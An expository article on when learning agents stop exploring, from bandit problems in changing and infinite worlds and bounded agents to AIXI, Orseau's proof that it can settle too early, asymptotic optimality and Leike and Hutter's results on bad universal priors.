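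Forcing the agent's actions to vary enough would solve the problem, but Keskin and Zeevi prove that similar fluctuations in the unknown number do not. The result of an uninformative action doesn't depend on the unknown number, so the agent can't tell when that number changes. A steady drift away from the value at which the agent is stuck does help, provided the drift is faster than a critical rate.

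They also find that limiting how much data the agent uses prevents incomplete learning in both fixed and slowly changing worlds. An estimate based on fewer observations varies more, and so does the action based on it. By adjusting how much data it uses, the agent can keep learning without ever exploring deliberately, and in a fixed world its estimates still become accurate.

### Information that goes stale

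The value of a test depends on how long its result stays useful. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, show what happens to an agent that ignores this. In their example, the agent tosses one of two coins each round and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but each round it has a 99 per cent chance of being replaced by a new coin chosen the same way.

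One toss reveals which kind of coin the second one is, but that coin will almost certainly have been replaced by the next round. The best agent never tosses the second coin and earns 99 cents per round. An agent using Thompson sampling tosses it at least 49.5 per cent of the time, forever, because it always has about an even chance of being a perfect coin. That agent earns at most 75 cents per round. With many unstable coins, of which 99 per cent always land tails, the Thompson sampling agent earns at most 2 cents per round.

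According to the formula behind the earlier table, an agent that counts all rounds equally should test the second coin only if the chance of replacement is below about 1 per cent per round. A perfect coin beats the first by one cent per toss, and a failed test costs 99 cents, so a successful test has to keep paying off for many rounds.

Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, in which the agent randomly draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards instead of a success rate for each arm. It then calculates the reward it would expect from each arm now if that sequence were going to happen, and pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. If an arm is stable, its future rewards are strong evidence about its present quality, so its expected reward varies widely from draw to draw and is sometimes the highest. If an arm changes quickly, its future rewards carry little information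 about the present, so its expected reward stays close to the arm's average. For the unstable coin in the example, the expected reward always lies between about 0.25 and 0.76, so predictive sampling never picks that coin over the 99 per cent coin. When nothing changes, the method is the same as Thompson sampling, and it explores less over time as usual.

An agent can therefore have no reason to explore even in a world that never stops changing. Exploration lasts only if the world changes slowly enough for what the agent learns to justify the test, but not so slowly that tests become vanishingly rare.

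### More arms than an agent can try

A world that never changes can also be too large to learn. Suppose there are infinitely many arms, each paying a fixed amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals the amount. An agent with $T$ rounds does nearly as well as possible by trying new arms until one pays more than $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$ and then staying with it. This takes $\sqrt{T}$ arms on average. With 10,000 rounds, the agent tries about 100 arms and earns about 100 less in total than it would from an arm that paid 1 every round. Half of that loss comes from searching and half from settling for an arm that pays slightly less than 1.

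Such an agent explores more as its horizon grows, but the share of its time spent exploring falls from 1 per cent over 10,000 rounds to 0.1 per cent over a million. It stops exploring even though it is certain that infinitely many better arms exist, because searching for one would lose more reward than the better arm would add.

A discounting agent behaves in the same way. Its optimal rule is to accept any arm that pays more than the Gittins index of an untried one, and the average number of arms it tries works out at

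$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

This is 11 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 101 at 0.9999. After that, the agent never explores again.

Random rewards make the search harder but don't change its scale. In 1997, Donald Berry and colleagues studied arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. They showed that for large $T$ the lowest achievable number of failures lies between $\sqrt{2T}$ and $2\sqrt{T}$, or between about 141 and 200 in 10,000 rounds. An endless supply of arms gives an agent a reason to explore longer before settling, but the share of rounds it spends exploring still tends to zero.

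### Agents smaller than their world

The agents so far can remember every result and compute the best response to it. An agent without that ability may never settle on one arm, even in a fixed world with only two. Robbins's rule, which stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure, needs one bit of memory to record the current arm, and it never stops using the worse arm. When the two arms are equally likely to be the better one, no rule with one bit of memory and no clock earns a higher long-run average. Any such rule that stopped switching would stay with an arm it had no reliable way of choosing.

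Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton generalised this idea in 2024 as the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is much larger than any agent in it. The agent therefore can't store the best fixed policy and should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current situation. Even a world with fixed laws can then seem to change, because the agent keeps meeting parts of it that its approximation doesn't fit.

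*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) had already defined what it means never to finish learning in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward. It starts with a set of fixed ways of behaving, called a basis, such as all the settings of a particular neural network. It describes an agent as switching between members of the basis in response to experience. The agent stops searching if it behaves like a single member for ever afterwards. An agent that never stops, under any possible history, is a continual learner. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

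For a fixed bandit, the basis can contain one policy for each arm, which always pulls that arm. An agent that follows the Gittins index can settle on one of these policies. An agent using upper confidence bounds is a continual learner because it always returns to the other arms. But if performance is the long-run average reward, the bandit isn't a continual learning problem, since the policy that always pulls the best arm is optimal and belongs to the basis.

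Abel and colleagues' example of a problem that does qualify uses ten mazes with the same layout of positions but different walls and rewards. At each step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that another maze replaces the current one without notice. They compare two versions of a standard learning algorithm, one that always gives new experience the same weight and one that gradually reduces this weight to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward. Both versions acted randomly 15 per cent of the time throughout, so the experiment shows the value of continued learning but not how much exploration is best.

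The definition depends on the choice of basis. An agent that alternates between two arms forever is a continual learner if the basis contains only "always pull the left arm" and "always pull the right arm". If the basis also contains "alternate", the agent is not a continual learner, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Abel and colleagues accept this and reply that memory and computing power limit which bases make sense in practice. Their definition also sets no minimum for exploration. A continual learner may keep changing its policy in response to its ordinary observations, or explore so rarely that the share of time it spends exploring tends to zero.

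Bowling and Elelimy (2025) go further in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that focusing on optimal policies and measuring success mainly by the expected sum of rewards works against the aims of continual learning. If they are right, Bayes-optimality is the wrong standard for continual learning agents, and theorems about when a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring have less bearing on how these agents should behave.

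*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) removed the need to set the agent's limits by hand. It places the agent inside its environment as a finite program that the environment runs. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule, could be such an environment, for example, because it can carry out any computation. The agent occupies a finite region of an unlimited grid, so the environment is larger than the agent, however much capacity the agent has.

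They then give the agent a goal called interactivity, which rewards future behaviour that is complex in itself but predictable from the agent's past. An agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In their experiments, they measured interactivity by how much lower an agent's prediction error was if it kept learning than if it stopped. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks achieved more of it as they grew.

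This result establishes endless learning only for agents that pursue interactivity, a goal that by design requires them to keep seeking experience they can't yet predict but can learn to predict. An embedded agent that pursued only ordinary reward might find a small region of its world where a simple routine earns high reward, and stay there without learning anything more. An agent smaller than its world will always be ignorant of something, but whether it should try to learn more still depends on how valuable the knowledge would be to it.

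## AIXI and the proof that it stops exploring, 2000–2013

Limited memory and computing power can keep an agent exploring for longer. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has unlimited memory and computing power and considers every world that a computer program could generate. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI can stop exploring while a better option is still available.

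### How AIXI chooses

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Its history is the record of all its actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns the next observation and reward, or a probability for each possible result. The reward in a bandit depends only on the latest action, but in the environments AIXI considers it can also depend on the whole history, so one action may lead to a reward thousands of cycles later or make that reward permanently unobtainable.

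AIXI is designed to act in an unknown environment, so it starts with a prior over all computable environments. Each one corresponds to a program for a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 100-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. The prior therefore favours simple environments without ruling out complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

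AIXI then updates by Bayes' rule. It keeps every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards in its history, given its actions, and discards the rest. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. The same method covers environments with random results, because such an environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

Finally, AIXI picks the action that leads to the highest expected reward. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. If its last cycle is $m$, its action in cycle $k$ is

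$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum adds the weights of all programs $q$ that, on the universal computer $U$, would turn these actions into these observations and rewards. The bracket is the total reward from now on. The alternating maxima and sums are the usual calculation backwards from the last choice. Each maximum picks an action, and each sum averages over its possible results. For an endless future, a discount weight $\gamma_t$ multiplies the reward at step $t$, and these discount weights have a finite sum.

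Like any Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. No computer could run AIXI exactly, and Hutter proposed it as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate.

### What Hutter hoped to prove

Solomonoff's predictor does not act on the sequence it predicts, and its predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities for any sequence generated by a computable process. Hutter wrote that if similar theorems held for an agent that acts, AIXI would be the first universal model of an optimal rational agent in any computable but unknown environment. He also conceded that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking".

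One candidate was asymptotic optimality, which allows an agent any finite amount of time to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. Let $V^\pi_\mu(t)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$ from step $t$ onwards, divided by the sum of the discount weights from that step onwards. With rewards between 0 and 1, this value also lies between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\mu(t)$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class under study,

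$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\mu(t) - V^\pi_\mu(t)\big] = 0,$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall disappears:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\mu(t) - V^\pi_\mu(t)\big] = 0.$$

A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps they affect shrinks to zero. In a bandit with a fixed discount factor, an agent that uses upper confidence bounds meets the weak standard but not the strong one, because every return to the worse arm lowers the agent's value by at least a fixed amount. An agent that has settled on the worse arm meets neither standard.

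Both definitions compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current position. Once an agent falls into a trap, a state it can't recover from, it therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better there.

In a 2004 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. He had already proved a stronger result for a much narrower class, environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always reach every state. There, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows without limit over time. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible part of a growing horizon. A bandit is the simplest such environment.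 But with a constant discount factor the horizon doesn't grow, and an optimal agent may settle on the wrong arm, as Rothschild's seller could settle on the wrong price.

### When another test is not worth its price

A small example shows how a Bayes-optimal agent can give up on a test that would have succeeded. Action β always gives a reward of 0.5. Action α starts a ten-step test that gives no reward while it runs. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the simplest world, in which every test fails. In the other worlds, the first success comes on the first test, the second, the third and so on, and every step after it gives a reward of 1. The agent assigns these worlds probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, much as AIXI gives less weight to longer programs.

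With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step delay multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.904. Taking β forever has a value of 0.5, a successful test has 0.904, and a failed test followed by β has 0.452. The test is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 10.6 per cent.

| Failed tests so far | Chance that the next test succeeds | Chance that some later test would succeed |
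|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 1.5% |

*The last column includes the next test.*

The agent tests twice and then takes β forever, although it still assigns a 20 per cent chance to further testing eventually doubling its income. It never learns whether a third test would have succeeded. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent needs only a 1 per cent chance to keep testing, so it stops after six failures instead of two.

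### Orseau's theorem

Orseau proved that AIXI can stop exploring in the same way, as can any agent that is Bayes-optimal under a fixed prior over all computable environments. In Leike's short proof, the agent is in an environment $\mu$ where action β gives a reward of 1/2, while action α starts a run of steps that give no reward whatever the agent does. After the run, the agent can choose between α and β again. A run that starts at step $t$ lasts until at most $1/t$ of the agent's discounted future remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, the run lasts 688 steps at $t = 1{,}000$ and 1,375 steps at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Taking α in $\mu$ therefore leaves the agent with a value of at most $1/t$.

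Suppose AIXI is in $\mu$ and takes α infinitely often. Its true value at those moments tends to zero. Its estimate of that value must also tend to zero, because AIXI's predictions about the policy it actually follows become accurate over time.

But $\mu$ never makes a wrong prediction, so AIXI's probability for $\mu$ never drops below its prior weight, $w$. Always taking β has a value of 1/2 if $\mu$ is the true environment, so its expected value is at least $w/2$, and AIXI's best plan must be at least as good. This contradicts AIXI's estimate tending to zero, so there is some step $t_0$ after which AIXI never takes α again.

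Another environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$, after which α always gives a reward of 1. It is computable because its program needs only the program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$. AIXI gets the same results in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it behaves the same and takes β forever. AIXI's value is 1/2 at every later step, when it could have been 1, so the average shortfall tends to 1/2. AIXI therefore isn't even weakly optimal, and Hutter's conjecture is false. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

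The proof works for any computable discount function because the run gets longer as the agent's horizon grows. If a test always took ten steps, the reward lost by testing would become negligible for an agent that looked further and further ahead. In $\mu$, the test lengthens with the horizon, so testing still means losing almost all the reward the agent could get.

The same reasoning limits how many tests AIXI can make. Late in its life, when $1/t$ is negligible, AIXI takes α only if the chance it assigns to a result other than the run of zeros that $\mu$ predicts is at least half its current probability for $\mu$. When the zeros arrive, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else, and its probability for $\mu$ rises. If that probability is $1/N$, each test lowers $N$ by at least about 1/2, and $N$ can't go below 1.

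With a prior weight of 1/1,000, AIXI can therefore make at most about 2,000 such tests, but the limit rises to about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ if the shortest program for $\mu$ has 100 bits. The theorem implies that exploration in $\mu$ must end, but not that it ends soon.

### Learning only from the actions taken

The proof relies on a theorem about what AIXI does learn. Let $\xi$, the Greek letter xi, stand for AIXI's weighted mixture of environments. For any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the mixture,

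$$V^\pi_\xi(t) - V^\pi_\mu(t) \to 0$$

with probability 1, as long as $\pi$ is the policy that generates the history. The agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do therefore becomes correct. Researchers call this on-policy learning.

The theorem doesn't cover policies the agent isn't following. AIXI makes few prediction errors in total, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. In $\nu$, AIXI correctly predicts a reward of 1/2 every time it takes β, but only taking α would reveal that its prediction about α is wrong.

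Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because its forecasts don't affect what it sees next, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. AIXI's actions do determine its data, the same feature that Brezzi and Lai found to cause incomplete learning in bandits. The fault lies in how AIXI chooses actions rather than in how it reasons from the results. Leike points out that a Bayesian agent would learn enough to act optimally if its history came from another policy that explored enough. With an unfavourable prior, AIXI may not explore at all.

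The journal version of Orseau's proof, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behaviour as sometimes suboptimal but still the most rational. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau listed exploration and curiosity among the properties of cognition that AIXI unifies.

### What any agent can achieve

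Lattimore and Hutter asked whether an agent that isn't Bayes-optimal could do better. They proved that if the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

Their proof starts with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each one would pull its value well below 1/2. The second environment is identical until the policy has stopped. After that, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". With a discount factor of 0.99, the run takes 29 steps, and a policy that made it would have a value of about 0.75. The strongly optimal policy never makes this run, so its value stays at 1/2 or below. It therefore can't be strongly optimal in the second environment as well.

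Leike stresses that this result holds only for deterministic policies. The value of a randomised policy is an average over its own future random choices, so it can still reach the optimum if the policy explores with a probability that shrinks to zero. Catt (2022) reports that a randomised agent called Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal.

Whether an agent can meet the weak standard depends on the discount function. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets it. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally takes the best action for the first one that fits its history. At each step $n$, it has a $1/n$ chance of starting a burst of about $\ln n$ random actions. On average, it starts about 14 bursts and takes about 95 random actions in the first million steps.

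The bursts keep recurring and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but the share of time they take up tends to zero. If the agent's current model keeps leading to poor choices, some burst will happen to follow the best plan for long enough to contradict the model. The agent then moves to the next environment on the list that fits its observations. It never moves past the true environment, so it changes its model only finitely many times.

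This guarantee is not useful in practice because the learning can take so long. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires bursts of 368 steps to be sure of exposing an error that lowers the agent's value by 0.025, and the bursts reach that length only around step $10^{160}$.

The agent is also incomputable, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic policy can meet even the weak standard. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the policy's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy receives 0 at every step, when it could have received 1. Lattimore and Hutter think this matters less than it may seem, because such an environment is roughly as complex as the policy and would be a problem mainly in an adversarial world.

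If the discount function puts enough weight on the distant future, no policy, computable or not, can be weakly optimal. Suppose the discount weight at step $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$. The weights from step $t$ onwards then add up to $1/t$, so half of the remaining weight lies at step $2t$ or later. That is at least 1,000 steps ahead for an agent at step 1,000, and at least a million steps ahead at step 1,000,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, half of the remaining weight always lies within the next 69 steps.

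When an agent's horizon grows this fast, a reward can matter even if unlocking it takes a run of lower rewards from step $t$ to step $2t$. If the agent keeps making such runs, each one accounts for about half of all its steps by the time it ends, so the agent's average shortfall never disappears. If it stops, it fails in an environment where one more run would have unlocked the reward.

A longer horizon made a bandit agent less likely to abandon a good arm, and a growing horizon helped in environments that an agent can explore in a fixed number of steps. Here, a growing horizon also lengthens the tests the agent needs. Geometric discounting avoids this problem because the agent's horizon stays fixed, so the tests can take up a shrinking share of its lifetime.

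Lattimore and Hutter expected AIXI to become weakly optimal if it also explored in bursts. Later researchers designed several agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal.

### Certain enough

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues describe AIXI's exploration more favourably in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Orseau co-wrote. They treat AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence and say that it solves the exploration–exploitation trade-off implicitly, because actions that reduce its uncertainty can lead to higher expected rewards later. Unlike agents with a built-in bonus for novelty, AIXI values such actions only when it expects the knowledge to be useful. They write that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

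This account is consistent with Orseau's theorem. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its prior, but doesn't earn the highest possible reward in each one. Orseau's $\nu$ is an environment in which AIXI earns much less than the highest possible reward. A policy that avoids that loss can't do better than AIXI on the weighted average, because AIXI's average is already the highest possible.

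In Orseau's example, AIXI stops exploring without any evidence that it is in $\mu$ rather than $\nu$, and it never gets any. If the program for $\nu$ is 20 bits longer, AIXI initially considers $\nu$ about a million times less likely than $\mu$, and the ratio is the same after a billion more steps of taking β. AIXI stops because it expects another test to lose more reward than it would gain. It has "sufficient certainty" only in that sense, although the other account's phrase could suggest that AIXI has found out everything it needs to know.

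*From AGI to ASI* also makes a broader claim than Orseau proved. It describes stopping as what AIXI does in general, while Lattimore and Hutter describe the theorem as showing that AIXI stops exploring in some environments and after some histories. In a world that keeps changing, an agent can be certain of the rules and still have reason to explore. In the earlier example with a safe arm paying 0.6, suppose AIXI has learned how often the risky arm switches. If AIXI is patient enough and the switches are infrequent enough, it will keep retesting the risky arm forever.

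## How a bad prior can prevent exploration, 2015

In Orseau's example, AIXI explores for a while and then stops, but with another prior it may never explore at all. Although AIXI favours short programs, a program's length depends on which universal computer runs it, just as the length of code depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some choices of computer make AIXI follow an arbitrary fixed policy.

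The choice of universal computer matters little for prediction. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first reads a fixed-length translator. On a computable sequence of bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. A 100-bit translator therefore adds at most 100 to that limit, however long the sequence is. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice matters only for short sequences. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

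### Building the dogmatic prior

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, a small number $\varepsilon$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left arm". It adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After any other action, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

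$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal prior, because $\xi$ gives some weight to every computable environment and $\xi'$ keeps a fraction of that weight. (The weights may add up to less than 1, since only their proportions matter.)

Bayes' rule shifts weight between $\nu$ and $\xi$ only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent sees. While the agent follows $\pi$, they never do. The share of $\nu$ therefore stays at

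$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

for as long as the agent obeys. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and it is still 0.91 after a million obedient steps.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from following $\pi$. The table shows what it expects from each choice.

| | If $\nu$ is true (0.91) | If $\xi$ is true (0.09) | Expected value |
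|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Depart from $\pi$ | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.09 |

Even if departing led to the highest possible reward in every ordinary world, it would be worth only 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The agent therefore never departs, so it never gets the evidence that could show its fear is unfounded. Unlike Rothschild's seller, who gave up on a price after customers had refused it, this agent avoids the alternatives without having seen any bad result from them.

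The theorem holds for any computable $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon$ above zero. If the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and its expected average discounted reward from continuing, under $\xi$, is above $\varepsilon$, then the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. This expected reward can differ from the reward the agent has received. If $\pi$ earns 0.5 at every step, the agent's estimate approaches 0.5, because AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows, but the estimate could be lower early on.

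A small enough $\varepsilon$ makes AIXI follow $\pi$ during those early steps, whatever happens. This works for any given number of steps, because there are only finitely many histories of a given length and $\xi$ predicts some positive reward from $\pi$ after each of them. Since discounting makes later rewards negligible, AIXI can be made to earn almost exactly what $\pi$ earns in every environment.

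A weaker fear can still prevent a particular improvement. If the agent gets 0.5 from $\pi$ and is sure that another action would give 0.6 forever in an ordinary world, it will keep following $\pi$ when it thinks the probability of hell is above one sixth. At exactly one sixth, the other action is worth 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as $\pi$.

### When the agent breaks out

An agent that expects little reward from $\pi$ may depart from it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the best alternative to $\pi$ is worth 0.8 in an ordinary world. Departing is then worth 0.8 × 0.1/1.1, or about 0.073, so the agent departs once it expects less than that from $\pi$. If its next reward is positive, this contradicts $\nu$, whose weight drops to zero, and from then on the agent reasons from $\xi$ alone. But it has no reason to depart while it expects reasonably good rewards from $\pi$.

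In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any arm with a positive expected reward. It can also make AIXI predict worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that predicts every third bit correctly. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

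In this task, an agent that cares only about the next reward disobeys $\pi$ once it has learned that $\pi$ is about to predict the wrong bit. It expects almost no reward for obeying, so even a 9 per cent chance of reward for the other answer is better. An agent that looks further ahead also counts the rewards from $\pi$'s later correct predictions, which it would lose in hell.

### Priors that make every action equal, or forbid all of them

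The indifference prior applies to an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps, $m$. Suppose it has two actions. The computer that defines this prior reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a list of switches, one for each step. If a switch is on, the computer swaps the agent's two actions at that step before running the rest of the program.

Every list of switches has the same weight, so any action the agent picks has an even chance of acting as the other one. The agent may work out from the results how earlier switches were set, but it can't use this to predict later ones. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to explore or exploit, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

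In a 2016 thesis, Leike added the Gödel prior, which disables AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl acts on a program only if it can prove that the program doesn't overestimate its own future reward. The Gödel prior's computer also searches for a contradiction in the system of arithmetic that AIXItl uses for its proofs. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high value. A consistent system contains no contradiction, so the search never affects the computer's output. But Kurt Gödel showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore can't rule out the impossibly high value, so it approves no programs and never acts.

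### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones. Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some shared history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better than B in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

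AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The score of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted reward in each environment, weighted by the prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^\pi_\nu.$$

AIXI maximises the same sum, so it gets the top score if the test uses AIXI's prior. If the two priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. To show this, Leike and Hutter take a computable policy that scores almost as badly as possible and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow that policy.

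One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a test on which it scores badly. Suppose the test puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. There is also a prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

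These results are consistent with AIXI's Bayes-optimality. Genewein and colleagues still used the Legg–Hutter score in 2026 and described AIXI as its upper bound, but that bound holds only if the agent and the test share a prior. Hutter had expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but Leike concludes that, until someone offers new arguments for its optimality, AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

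### How unnatural is the dogmatic prior?

One objection is that Leike and Hutter chose these priors to make AIXI fail. They say that the computers behind the indifference and dogmatic priors should count as unnatural. In an ordinary programming language, a program that punishes every departure from $\pi$ is about as long as one that rewards every departure, so the punishments and rewards roughly cancel. The dogmatic prior gives one particular threat of punishment ten times as much weight as everything else combined, with no evidence to justify it.

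Turning this objection into a rule that excludes such priors is harder. One proposal requires a short translator between the chosen computer and a standard one. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since running ordinary programs on its computer takes $m$ extra bits, or 1,000 for a lifetime of 1,000 steps. But the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs only four extra bits, and the Gödel prior needs none. Translating in the other direction takes more bits for a complicated $\pi$, but few for a simple one such as "do nothing". Four bits would raise the limit on the number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes by at most four, yet they can keep AIXI on one policy forever. Leike and Hutter add that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard computer.

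In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to do without a standard computer. Müller considered universal computers that emulate one another at random, expecting unnatural ones to be hard to emulate. If the process settled into stable long-run frequencies, they would measure how natural each computer is. Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all computers, and thought the reason suggested that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the set to a smaller class may remove part of the arbitrariness in choosing one.

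*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) allows negative rewards and proposes, as one desirable property, that the computer treat reward and punishment alike, so that an agent that ignores rewards gets an intelligence score of 0. Such a computer would give a world that punishes departures the same weight as the same world with the sign of every reward reversed.

Symmetry alone doesn't rule out a dogmatic prior. Suppose that in one world obeying $\pi$ pays 0.5 per step and departing from it leads to −1 forever. In the mirror image, obeying pays −0.5 and departing leads to +1 forever. A patient agent that splits nearly all its weight equally between these two worlds obeys at first, because one obedient step safely reveals which world it is in. If it receives 0.5, it rules out the mirror image and still expects departing to lead to −1 forever. A follow-up, *Universal Agent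 Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), still describes intrinsically desirable properties of a universal computer as elusive.

Another proposal, from *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), is to use the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The paper also reports that Solomonoff had found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought a prior should reflect what its user already knew.

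Knowledge can weaken a bad prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests giving a predictor all existing scientific knowledge before it starts, which would make the choice of computer mostly irrelevant. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) likewise expected AIXI to score highly on any reference machine if it could train on sample environments first. But for an agent that acts, such data discredit $\nu$ only if they show a departure from $\pi$ that didn't end in hell. For any finite record of actions and results, one can choose a $\pi$ that matches the recorded actions, so that in $\nu$ only later departures lead to hell. So no amount of data excludes every dogmatic prior, although the right data would exclude any particular one.

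Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that without a principled way to choose the computer, the method is either subjective or essentially uncomputable. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) states that there is no universal prior.

The lack of a natural prior doesn't make a dogmatic one likely. A designer would have to choose it, or accidentally choose a computer with the same bias. But even a natural prior wouldn't make AIXI explore enough, since Orseau's theorem covers every universal prior. It could only affect how much AIXI explores before it stops.

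Excluding traps from the prior would protect the agent better. Hutter's theorem about finite worlds in which the agent can always reach every state holds for any weighting of those worlds. None of them contains a permanent hell, so an agent that considers only such worlds and has a growing horizon can't stay dogmatic. This protection relies on the assumption that the real world has no traps either, which AIXI can't make because it considers every computable world.

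The other remedy is to change how the agent acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, still treats dogmatic priors as a limitation of AIXI and suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling. An agent that sometimes departs from $\pi$, even when it expects a lower reward for doing so, will find out whether the threat is real. But if the threat is real, the agent can't undo the departure.

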